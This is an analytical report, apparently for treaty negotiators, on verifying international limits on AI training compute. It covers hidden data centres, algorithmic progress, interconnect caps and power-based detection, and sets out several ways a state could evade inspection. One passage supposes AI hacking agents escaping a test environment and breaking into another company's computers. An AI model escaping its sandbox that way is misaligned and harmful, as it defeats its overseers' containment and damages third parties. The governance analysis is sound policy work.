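This is probably the most useful arrangement for a diplomat, because it shows what a government could still find out without inspectors. There may be none in place while a treaty is being negotiated, or after a country leaves the treaty or expels them. For the training limit, the government might find a suspicious building but would have trouble learning what the chips inside were doing.

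The methods in the first row have obvious countermeasures. Wasil and colleagues mention putting a data centre underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water, or building it inside a power plant, where its electricity use would attract less attention. A state could also buy equipment through shell companies or make its own chips.

The classes overlap because some methods need more cooperation than their class implies. Wasil and colleagues say that inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect a forbidden training run, so permission to enter the building isn't enough without an agreement about hardware. Whistleblowing is classed as needing nobody's cooperation, but a state could stop its employees from contacting the verifier. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, which, as Baker and colleagues point out, depend on the prover's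 cooperation.

Wasil and colleagues compare combined methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice covers holes in the one before. This works if the methods address the same problem. Satellite images, customs data and financial intelligence can all help to find a hidden data centre, so it makes sense to use them together, but none is much use for detecting a secret job in a known data centre. A government could adopt most of the ten methods and still have a serious gap in 2A. It would be more likely to notice the gap if it also checked the methods against the four subgoals.

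### Sorting by where the AI runs

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) begins with kinds of agreement. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify many agreements to share knowledge or pool resources, because these resemble older treaties. Rules about computation are harder to verify, and the main division is between AI in data centres and AI in mobile devices, such as weapons.

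They judge that states couldn't yet verify detailed rules for data centres but probably could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" in the same period.

The difference is largely due to secrecy. A data centre stays in one place, and inspectors can put equipment around it. To prove that the AI in a drone can't fire its weapon, a military might have to show inspectors the drone's design, and almost any detail of the design could help an enemy defeat it. The owner could also install different software after the inspection. One proposal is for the drone to carry a fingerprint of its model that inspectors could check later, perhaps even in battlefield wreckage, but the necessary hardware doesn't exist yet.

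A training limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would be checked entirely at data centres, because that is where models of that size are trained. It could therefore restrict which models are used in weapons without weapons inspections. This might not achieve much, since small models are often good enough for narrow military tasks, as Baker and colleagues note.

Harack and colleagues describe a choice between blunt and fine-grained ways to enforce such a limit. A blunt method arranges the hardware so that training a very large model is slow and expensive. Inspectors learn almost nothing about the owner's work, but some harmless work is slowed too, and Harack and colleagues doubt that this could ever amount to a complete ban. A fine-grained method could block the forbidden run and leave everything else at full speed, but it would need much more information about what the chips are doing, and perhaps human inspectors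 to interpret it. Interconnect limits look good in Scher and Thiergart's account because they are quick and discreet, but a government that wanted certainty might have to accept more intrusion.

Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install simple separate checking devices, for example in networking equipment, after as little as several months of focused work. They say the cost and difficulty of using these devices on a large scale are mostly unknown.

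The weakness of this scheme is that it gives limits on training, fine-tuning and inference the same optimistic five-year estimate, because a data centre can do all three. Yet Harack and colleagues say that deployment is generally harder to regulate than development, partly because the same answer from a model could help a legitimate security tester or a criminal. This also counts against the claim that most rules pose the same problem, because a verifier could know the model, data and code perfectly and still not know who was using the answer.

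### Two schemes from 2026

Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into seven that monitor, six that verify and seven that enforce. To monitor compliance with the 10²⁵ FLOP limit, a verifier could check a cloud company's billing records for customers who had used several million chip-hours. To verify a declared run, the verifier could replay some of the training steps between copies of the weights that the developer had saved. A chip that stopped at a preset number of FLOP would enforce the limit.

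The distinction helps because governments can easily have one of these without the others. The European Union already has a rule at 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari rates compute licensing as "currently deployable" when it relies on developers' reports, but says it "requires R&D" when hardware has to enforce it. A negotiator who heard only that licensing was ready might not realise that the ready version depends on developers reporting honestly.

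Ansari's scheme is less useful for finding gaps. FlexHEGs appear under monitoring, verification and enforcement, so one unbuilt device can make all three columns look fuller. The columns also don't separate methods that find hidden chips from methods that check known chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten organise their scheme around that separation. They think of AI chips as being inside or outside a system of control, and they divide the problem into three tasks:

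- preventing chips inside the system from breaking the rule
- making sure that new chips enter the system
- finding existing chips that are still outside it

The first task covers subgoals 1A, 1B and 2A. The other two cover 2B, one for new chips and one for old chips. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared mostly address the first task.

They then ask how each task changes as violations require less computing. The first task stays manageable, in their view, because inspectors can monitor each chip separately and, as a last resort, cut the power. Cutting the power also avoids the need to decide how to tell forbidden work from permitted work. The second stays manageable as long as only a few factories can make the chips. The third gets much harder, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings.

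A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts of power and usually has large cooling equipment that few other buildings of its size have. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program searching satellite images for data centres found all those above 10 megawatts and none of the four smaller ones. They conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100s even if nobody is trying to hide the site, and that a state that tried to hide a larger one might succeed.

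The compute threshold in the rule therefore makes a big difference. One of the eight proposals would ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Two others would require a licence at that level and ban runs only above 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit at the pace of the Commission's example.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
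| 1,000 | 8 months | 65 years |
| 10,000 | 24 days | 6½ years |
| 100,000 | 2½ days | 8 months |

A state could break the lower limit in less than a year at a site that satellites would probably miss. To break the higher limit as quickly, it would have to hide about 100,000 chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider difficult but not impossible. The two limits look almost the same in a scheme that sorts by policy goal, access or function. Both would need all four subgoals, but the lower limit depends far more on finding small sites.

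Baker and colleagues count satellite images as a supplement to stronger ways of finding chips, such as following them from the factory and talking to the people who handle them. If governments tracked all new chips, they would only have to find the old ones once. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million existing chips might still be unaccounted for after further tracing. A hidden site would need about one in a thousand of those chips to break the 10²⁵ limit in eight months.

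## Is the size of a training run still a sign of danger?

A hidden site that can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in eight months matters only if 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to train something dangerous. Nobody can measure the danger of a model that doesn't exist yet, so regulators and treaty designers have used the size of the training run instead. This was fairly reasonable in 2024, but developers have since learned to get similar results from much less training and to get more out of a model once it is trained.

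### The argument in 2024

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of treating training compute as a sign of danger. It argues that more compute usually lets a model predict its data better, that better prediction tends to come with better performance on real tasks, and that a more capable model can do more harm, partly because people rely on it more. These correlations are inexact. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while prediction improves smoothly, and the risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can cope. The paper therefore calls training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

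Supporters of compute thresholds prefer training compute to better proxies because it can be estimated earlier. A regulator can't test a model before it exists or count its users before its release, but a developer can calculate the FLOP in a training run before starting it. Cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the developer's code. Developers also can't easily evade a threshold by using less compute, because doing so with the same methods produces a worse model. Finally, larger training runs cost more, so a high threshold exempts small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million in chip time and 10²⁶ about $70 million.

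Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should be an initial filter that picks out models for regulators to examine. Tests of those models would then determine most of what the developer has to do. A treaty that bans training runs above a threshold relies much more heavily on the number, because no test comes afterwards. If the threshold catches a harmless model, a regulator using it as a filter wastes some of the developer's time, but a ban prevents the model from existing. So someone could accept their argument and still doubt that compute is a good enough proxy for a ban.

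In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) doubts that the size of a training run is good enough even as a filter. Small models were overtaking much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker attributes such gains to better data, better training methods and techniques that improve a model's answers at inference, which a count of training FLOP leaves out. Hooker also points out that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP rather than another number.

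The comparisons between models are weaker evidence than they look. They count parameters, but training compute also depends on the amount of data, so a small model may have had a long training run. They also tend to compare newer models with older ones. They do show that the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute changes over time. Heim and Koessler agree, but they expected the change to be gradual enough for regulators to keep up, so much of the disagreement is about how fast it happens.

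Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts automatically, for instance to cover a certain percentage of each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures. An adjusting threshold might suit a regulator who can only examine a few models a year. It wouldn't work well as a treaty limit, because the limit would rise if every country trained larger models.

### How fast does a fixed threshold lose its meaning?

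Algorithmic progress usually means a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and Thiergart used a figure of about 3× a year, meaning a model needs about a third as much training compute as an equally capable model did a year earlier. The figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied pre-training between 2012 and 2023.

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher used newer models to estimate how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. For each level of capability, Scher fitted a line through the models that had each reached it with less training compute than any before. The median rate was 16× a year, and a weighted average gave about 60×. Scher expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% confidence interval from 2× to 200×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver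 of AI progress* (February 2026) reviewed the available estimates and gave a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

If the rate is *r*, a model that once needed 10²⁵ FLOP needs 10²⁵ / *r*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. The table also shows how many H100s could train the model in eight months at the pace used earlier, starting at about 1,000.

| Progress per year | FLOP needed after 1 year | FLOP needed after 2 years | H100s needed after 2 years |
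|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | about 110 |
| 10× | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | about 10 |
| 20× | 5 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²² | 2 or 3 |

At 3× a year, governments could cut the limit tenfold roughly every two years, but they would soon be looking for sites the size of a shipping container. At 10× or 20×, they would be looking for a few servers. Which row is right largely determines whether a limit on training can last for a decade or only a couple of years.

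Epoch AI's 10× is probably the better guide for a limit on training, despite being older than the newest estimate, which seems to favour the first row. That newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), combines four others and gets about 2.5× a year, but it mainly measures the falling cost of running a model that achieves a given test score. The paper uses estimates from training only as a cross-check, because it is about how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also measures the cost of running models, and finds that better algorithms reduce it by about 3× a year.

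None of these numbers is very reliable. Developers often don't publish their training compute, so researchers have to fit lines to a handful of models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a full year, that would imply an improvement of 5¹² times, or more than 200 million.

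### Would progress continue under a limit?

The historical rate of algorithmic progress might not hold under a treaty, because some of the savings in compute depend on large training runs. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and used about 3% of its training compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count only the compute used to train the small model. Distillation can spread the larger model's capabilities, but it doesn't let the small model go beyond them. If nobody had trained a dangerous model before the treaty, developers couldn't use distillation to make a small dangerous one.

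Some improvements in algorithms also help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the design behind today's language models with an older one. According to Epoch AI's account, the newer design was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper estimates that total progress over a decade may have been only about 20× for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000× for the field. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of discoveries may have come from applying a few of them at larger and larger scales.

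*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve capabilities only while there is enough training compute to take advantage of them. If compute stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stagnate. In that case, a limit on training would slow the progress that makes the limit obsolete.

I wouldn't rely on this very heavily, as a treaty negotiator.

 

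There are two reasons for caution. First, the paper extrapolates from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs 100,000 times larger. Second, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes, developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If a treaty ruled out large runs, developers would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well on a small scale.

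### Those with the most compute stay ahead

Algorithmic progress helps developers with many chips as well as those with few. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone, including the biggest spenders, gets better performance for the same money. New and dangerous capabilities are therefore likely to appear first in models from the developers with the most compute, even while older capabilities spread.

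*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studies 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and attributes 80–90% of the performance of the leading models to training compute. Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell by a factor of 50, and the efficiency of two models from the same company could differ by a factor of more than 40. So a very large run is still a good sign that a model will be near the frontier, but a small run is poor evidence that a model can't do what last year's best models did.

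The lead may also be short. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year.

A treaty would change the performance effect, because nobody could legally stay ahead by training on a larger scale. The best permitted models would still improve as methods did. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier models grows 5× a year. If algorithms also improve by 3× a year, the combined gain without a limit is 15× a year, or 225× over two years. With compute frozen, the same gain would take about five years. If algorithms improve by 10× a year instead, the two-year gain without a limit is 2,500×, which would take about three and a half years with compute frozen. This rough calculation treats compute and better methods as interchangeable and assumes that research continues at the same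 speed. It suggests that a limit could slow the frontier considerably without stopping it.

A fixed threshold covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025, and the trend implied about 30 by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator might want to raise the threshold to avoid examining all of them, but concern about what small runs can now produce is a reason to lower it.

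### More capability without a larger training run

GPT-5 is the clearest exception among leading models to the pattern that more capable models use more training compute. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but still outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding.

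The difference came from post-training. Since about September 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that this lets a developer use roughly a tenth as much pre-training for the same performance. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. GPT-5 probably cost more to develop in total than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI also spent more on experiments, but a limit on the size of a single run wouldn't count those experiments.

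Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, with OpenAI returning to larger training runs for GPT-6 once it had learned to scale up the new methods. But even if training runs keep growing, reasoning seems to have made models improve faster. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

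Reasoning also makes inference a source of capability, because a model that can make good use of more time may do better when its owner runs it for longer, without changing the weights. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as models above it. A model at the level of GPT-4 probably couldn't make use of 100,000 times as much inference compute, since performance levels off at some point unless researchers find a way to keep improving it. But the paper also reproduces results from the ARC Prize in which compute grew by a factor of 10,000 without performance levelling off.

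Adding inference to the total would not easily fix this. The developer knows the training compute when training ends, but the amount of inference depends on how each user runs the model, so the same weights could be below the threshold for one user and above it for another.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that if dangerous capabilities require a great deal of inference, they may only be possible on large clusters, which a treaty would already monitor. That helps only if the monitoring covers inference, and some measures, such as interconnect limits, are meant to leave most inference alone.

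Running a model can also cause harm when the model isn't serving customers. For example, while a developer is testing how well its AI agents can hack, the agents could get out of the test environment and break into another company's computers.

A strict enough limit on training might have prevented the developer from building such capable agents, but the harm would come from running them. A ban on releasing the agents wouldn't prevent that harm, and an inspector looking only for forbidden training runs would find no violation.

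### What the law counts

Existing laws count some of the work that improves a model after pre-training. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the compute total if they happen before deployment. California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run together with the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶ and requires safety plans and incident reports from large developers. The revoked American order used the same threshold and required companies to tell the government about their planned training runs, protection of the weights, and safety test results.

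Heim and Koessler favored counting only the compute used in pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total at the time, and including it would have meant that the many companies that adapt other people's models had to keep recalculating the total. The first reason has become weaker as developers have used more compute for reinforcement learning.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that none of them attaches an obligation to inference. A developer above the European threshold still has to report serious incidents after release, but running a model doesn't count toward the threshold, no matter how long it runs.

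Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that European Union regulators can also classify a model by its capabilities, using benchmarks and other indicators, so the rules might still cover a small model distilled from a large one. This is easier for a regulator than for rival governments, which would have to agree on the tests and trust each other to submit the right model.

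### Which goals a size limit still serves

Barnett gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and any model that somebody can train below the threshold must be safe. The evidence still supports the first condition fairly well for frontier models. The second becomes harder to satisfy every year, unless governments keep lowering the threshold or slow the research that makes small runs more powerful.

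A size limit therefore still makes sense for delaying the first dangerous model, because the leading developers are the most likely to build it and will probably use a lot of compute. The limit also gives regulators an easy way to choose which models to examine, provided they update it and can add smaller models that do unexpectedly well. It is much less suitable for permanently preventing anyone from reproducing a known capability, because the compute needed to do so keeps falling.

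Barnett's proposed agreement would restrict research into more efficient training as well as training itself. Verifiers could track the relatively few researchers able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly. This would be intrusive, and a government might refuse to let inspectors question people in classified programmes. It is still more practical than trying to reverse algorithmic progress, which Barnett considers almost impossible.

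A limit on new training runs does very little to control models that already exist. A model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but its owner can then run it on a few. If the model is good enough at AI research, the owner could use it to find more efficient training methods, and so make the limit obsolete without breaking it.

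## Can chips be shown not to be training a large model without reading their code?

If a government won't let a rival's inspectors read the code on its chips, the inspectors can still learn something from the kind of chips in a building, the speed of the links between them, and the power they use. These methods reveal much less than reading the code would, and they all rely on assumptions about how developers train models. Some of those assumptions have held up better than others since 2024.

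### Chips that are too weak or too few

Scher and Thiergart would ignore most consumer graphics chips. This is safe only if nobody can combine enough of them to train a large model. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. A network that fast could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. But home internet connections are a serious obstacle. With ordinary training methods and a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years.

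Better methods can remove much of this obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training projects on pooled computers have been growing about 20-fold a year, but doesn't expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade. A treaty limit may be well below the frontier, however. Templar, the largest active network Epoch AI found, runs at about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so it could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice anyone pooling consumer chips on a large scale. That is probably a better reason to leave these chips out than their weakness.

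A verifier could also ignore small groups of powerful chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²². At the pace of the European Commission's example, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 15 days to reach 10²². An exempt group of chips could therefore be used to break the approval rule much more easily than the ban, even without being linked to other groups.

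### Why inference chips don't settle the matter

Inspectors could leave inference chips alone if the chips couldn't train models, but Scher and Thiergart found in late 2024 that some could. For example, someone had already published instructions for training on Amazon's Inferentia.

Other, more restrictive designs perform operations in a fixed order that suits inference, and lack the operations for working backward through the model to correct its weights. A company might be unable to get around these limits, but a state with billions of dollars might do the missing work elsewhere or approximate it, so Scher and Thiergart think such chips would be more useful for domestic regulation than for a treaty.

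Manufacturers could try to design chips that are impractical for training. Scher and Thiergart estimate that designing and testing such a chip would take at least two years, and say it might be effectively impossible if researchers invented training methods to suit the chip. The new chips would also have to make up a large share of all AI chips before they made inspectors' work much easier. Even a chip that could only do inference could help with training, by generating text that is used to train models on other chips.

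### The arithmetic of an interconnect limit

An interconnect limit works with ordinary chips. It slows the link between each pod and everything outside it. Training across pods usually relies on data parallelism, in which every pod trains a complete copy of the model on a different share of the data. After each step, the pods average their gradients to keep their copies identical.

Scher and Thiergart calculate a cap for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly in pods of 128 H100s. Each training step covered about 16 million tokens and took around 6.2 seconds.

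| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients in one exchange | 405 billion numbers × 2 bytes | about 812 GB |
| Speed for ordinary training | 812 GB ÷ 6.2 seconds | 131 GB/s in each direction |
| Speed for text | 40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits | 85 KB/s |
| Training speed ÷ text speed | 131 GB/s ÷ 85 KB/s | about 1.5 million |
| Speed for economical training | 8.12 GB ÷ 620 seconds | 13.1 MB/s in each direction |
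| Proposed cap | a little above the speed for text | 125 KB/s, or 1 megabit per second |
| Slowdown | 13.1 MB/s ÷ 125 KB/s | about 100 times |

The figure for text comes from Meta's report that 16 chips could process about 5,000 input tokens per second, which would be 40,000 for a pod of 128. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any one of them. The same 16 chips generated only about 1,000 output tokens per second, or 17 KB/s for a whole pod, so Scher and Thiergart use the higher input rate to be safe.

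A state that wanted to cheat could shrink the gap of 1.5 million in two ways. It could exchange data less often, using a method called DiLoCo in which each pod trains alone for many steps and then shares only the total change in its weights. In experiments on small models, 100 steps between exchanges had worked fairly well. The state could also compress the data it sent. One experiment had compressed gradients 117-fold without harming the result, although it involved fine-tuning rather than pre-training. Scher and Thiergart allow a factor of 100 for each and multiply them, which they admit is crude. That gives the 8.12 GB every 620 seconds in the table.

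At 125 KB/s, sending 8.12 GB takes 18 hours. The pods would finish 100 steps in about ten minutes and then sit idle until the transfer finished. A 15-trillion-token run that would normally take 67 days would take about 19 years.

Meta's run used around 120 pods, so if the cap makes them 100 times slower, all of them together would train hardly faster than one pod alone, and there would be almost no point in connecting them. Choosing a smaller model wouldn't help, because it reduces the arithmetic along with the gradients. Larger steps would help, because the pods would exchange data less often for the same amount of training, but only as long as the model still learned well from them.

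### Splitting up the model instead of the data

Pods can also divide the model between them. In pipeline parallelism, the first pod runs the first few layers and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next pod. The pods don't need to exchange a full set of gradients, so this method is the more worrying one when the links are slow.

In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator claims to be running inference on 128 pods but is training one model 128 times as deep as Llama. They suppose the model is designed to pass on only 5,000 numbers per token, compared with 16,384 for Llama. At two bytes per number, the cap lets through 12.5 tokens per second. With 100-fold compression, the rate rises to 1,250 tokens per second, which is still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's run.

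This comparison somewhat overstates the cap's effect, because such a huge model would train slowly even with fast links. If each pod held as many parameters as Llama has in total, the same chips could process only about 20,000 tokens per second without a cap, and the cap would slow training by a factor of about 16 rather than 2,000. With the cap, though, the model would still train on only about 40 billion tokens a year. Llama, at less than a hundredth of the size, needed 15 trillion, so there seems to be little reason to train a model this way.

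The 100-fold compression was a guess in 2024. Epoch AI reports that the company Pluralis has since compressed activations up to 100-fold while training a model with 8 billion parameters. Researchers have therefore already achieved the compression that the safety margin allowed for, at least on a small scale.

### What the cap would cost

If the cap applied all the time, loading Llama into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest equipment with a physical switch that occasionally opens a fast link, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to watch these openings, since a link fast enough to bring in a new model could also carry training updates. However, a pod could take about 28,000 training steps between openings, while the DiLoCo experiments had shown only a small loss of quality with up to 500 steps between updates.

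To allow images and video, the operator could keep most pods for text and accept closer inspection of the rest. Alternatively, the cap could apply only to data leaving a pod, so that models could take images as input but not produce them. Scher and Thiergart aren't sure how to solve this problem.

The equipment seems fairly easy to make. An ordinary network cable carries at least a gigabit per second, a thousand times the cap, so the operator would have to install something slower. It is harder to make sure that data has no other way out of the pod. A good mobile phone connection is about 500 times as fast as the cap, and Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

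Because the limit is in the cables and switches rather than the chips, governments could relax it if they found a way to make large training runs safe. Governments would also find the limit easier to accept if they knew they could leave. But a country that abandoned the treaty could have its chips ready for training again very quickly.

A pod can also train a model without using its outside link. This hardly matters under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, which 128 H100s would need about five years to reach. They would need only six months to reach the limit of 10²⁴ in Scher and colleagues' draft, which came a year after the interconnect proposal. The lower limit would require either smaller pods, which would make it harder to run the largest models, or some other check on what each pod is doing. Faster chips would also reach a given limit sooner, so inspectors would need to define a pod by its computing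 power rather than its number of chips.

### Training across distant sites since 2024

It is hard to find enough electricity for training at one site, which gives developers a good reason to spread it over several. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that a large pre-training run does not need one big site, contrary to the conventional view. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), developers had already trained several frontier models across multiple data centres by July 2025.

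Those data centres could have very fast connections, but for verification it matters more how slow the connections can be. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, by Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), describes how a team at Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. Training ran about as fast as with all eight groups in one data centre. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary for Google DeepMind, Douillard (2026) adds that the links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centres can more or less provide. He also reports that the usual method was over 20 times slower on these links, but the full paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning to use that method would have arranged for faster links.

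The team also simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres. With one-second steps, the usual method needed 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while the new method needed 0.84. This roughly 240-fold reduction is large, but much smaller than the 10,000-fold reduction Scher and Thiergart had allowed for.

These results show that it has become much riskier to ignore a site because it has only a few thousand chips, since such sites can now work together over connections that wouldn't attract an inspector's attention. The results are fairly encouraging for the proposed cap on connection speed. The links in the American experiment were 2,000 to 5,000 times as fast as the cap, and the lowest requirement in the simulations with eight sites was 0.05 gigabits per second, or 50 times the cap. That requirement was for a small model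 with long steps and chips that were idle half the time.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues were mainly trying to keep training going when chips failed, so a state that cared only about using less bandwidth could presumably do better. How much better depends partly on compression. The researchers normally sent each number in 16 bits. The model's error barely changed with 4 bits, but rose by 32% with 2 bits and by 83% with 1. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over long fibre-optic links and got more mixed results. A language model with 70 million parameters tolerated 1 bit early in its training, but a far smaller model needed 5 bits when trained to the end.

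Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the data only by a factor of four. To reach a factor of 100, developers would also have to send only a small fraction of the numbers, choosing the most important ones. Epoch AI describes several ways of doing this and is optimistic about combining them with less frequent exchanges, but notes that many of these methods are untested at large scale. The other factor of 100, from exchanging less often, is better established. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, trained for 100 steps between exchanges.

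Dividing a run among more groups also tends to make training less efficient. Epoch AI estimates from earlier DiLoCo experiments that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and that 10,000 groups might need six times as much compute for the same result. By the same reasoning, 128 single-pod groups would need about 2.6 times as much. These estimates may overstate the loss for larger models, because Douillard, Rush and colleagues found little or no loss with eight groups on models of up to 9 billion parameters. But they tested no more than 16 groups, and a large secret run would need many more if each group were a single pod.

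### The same estimate for a mixture-of-experts model

Llama 3.1 uses all its parameters for every token, but many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of them. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that their method also worked for small mixture-of-experts models, so it is worth checking whether the cap would still hold.

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 63 million at a time, which makes roughly 235,000 steps. At two bytes per number, a pod in such a run would have to send about 1.3 terabytes per step, or 3.2 × 10¹⁷ bytes in total. Dividing this by 10,000, as for Llama, leaves 3.2 × 10¹³ bytes. Sending that much at 125 KB/s would take eight years, so if the run would otherwise have lasted two months, the cap would slow it by a factor of about 48.

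This is about half the slowdown for Llama, even though DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters. Its training steps were four times as large, so it needed far fewer exchanges. A cap that depends on current step sizes could therefore become weaker without any new invention.

The cap also causes a problem for inference. A model that uses a tenth as many parameters for each token can process very roughly ten times as many tokens on the same chips, so its text would need about 850 KB/s, well over the cap. If governments raised the cap tenfold to make room for it, the eight years would shrink to about ten months, and the slowdown would fall to a factor of five.

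Compressing the text would avoid this. Scher and Thiergart think operators could probably compress it from 17 bits per token to below one, which would bring the 850 KB/s down to 50 KB/s. For Llama, compression was an extra margin of safety, but it may be necessary for a cap that lets mixture-of-experts models run at full speed.

### Judging chips by their power use and traffic

Some chips will need faster links than any safe cap allows. Inspectors could try to recognise training on these chips from the outside, by measuring how much power they draw, how much data passes between them, or how much of their capacity is in use. Scher and colleagues would start their monitoring by distinguishing training from inference.

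Training a model and using it to answer questions produce different patterns of chip activity. Training keeps activity high for weeks. When a model answers a question, the chip first processes many tokens of the question at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time and spends more of its time fetching data from memory, so it uses less power.

Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, across ten kinds of model, using data from a computing cluster at MIT. The cluster's users weren't trying to disguise their work, and according to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested how accurate the classifiers are against people who are. Ansari also reports that they are less accurate when a training run is spread over several cloud companies. Training is hard to distinguish from other heavy computing, such as climate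 simulation, by power use alone, and nobody has published a false alarm rate for this method.

Even without deception, 95% accuracy might not be enough. Suppose a country runs 10,000 large jobs in a year, ten of them are forbidden, and the classifier is wrong about 5% of each kind. It would catch nine or ten of the forbidden jobs but also raise about 500 false alarms. Inspectors would have to investigate every flagged job, probably by asking to see the code.

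Scher and Thiergart give two reasons to expect worse results against a state. The verifier would have developed its classifier on its own chips and models, and the other country's might behave differently. The other country could also slow its training down to make it look like inference. If training used 40% of a chip's capacity and inference used 20%, for example, this disguise would double the time or the number of chips needed. An interconnect limit is harder to get around this way, because it slows joint training whether or not the operator disguises the training.

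### Signatures

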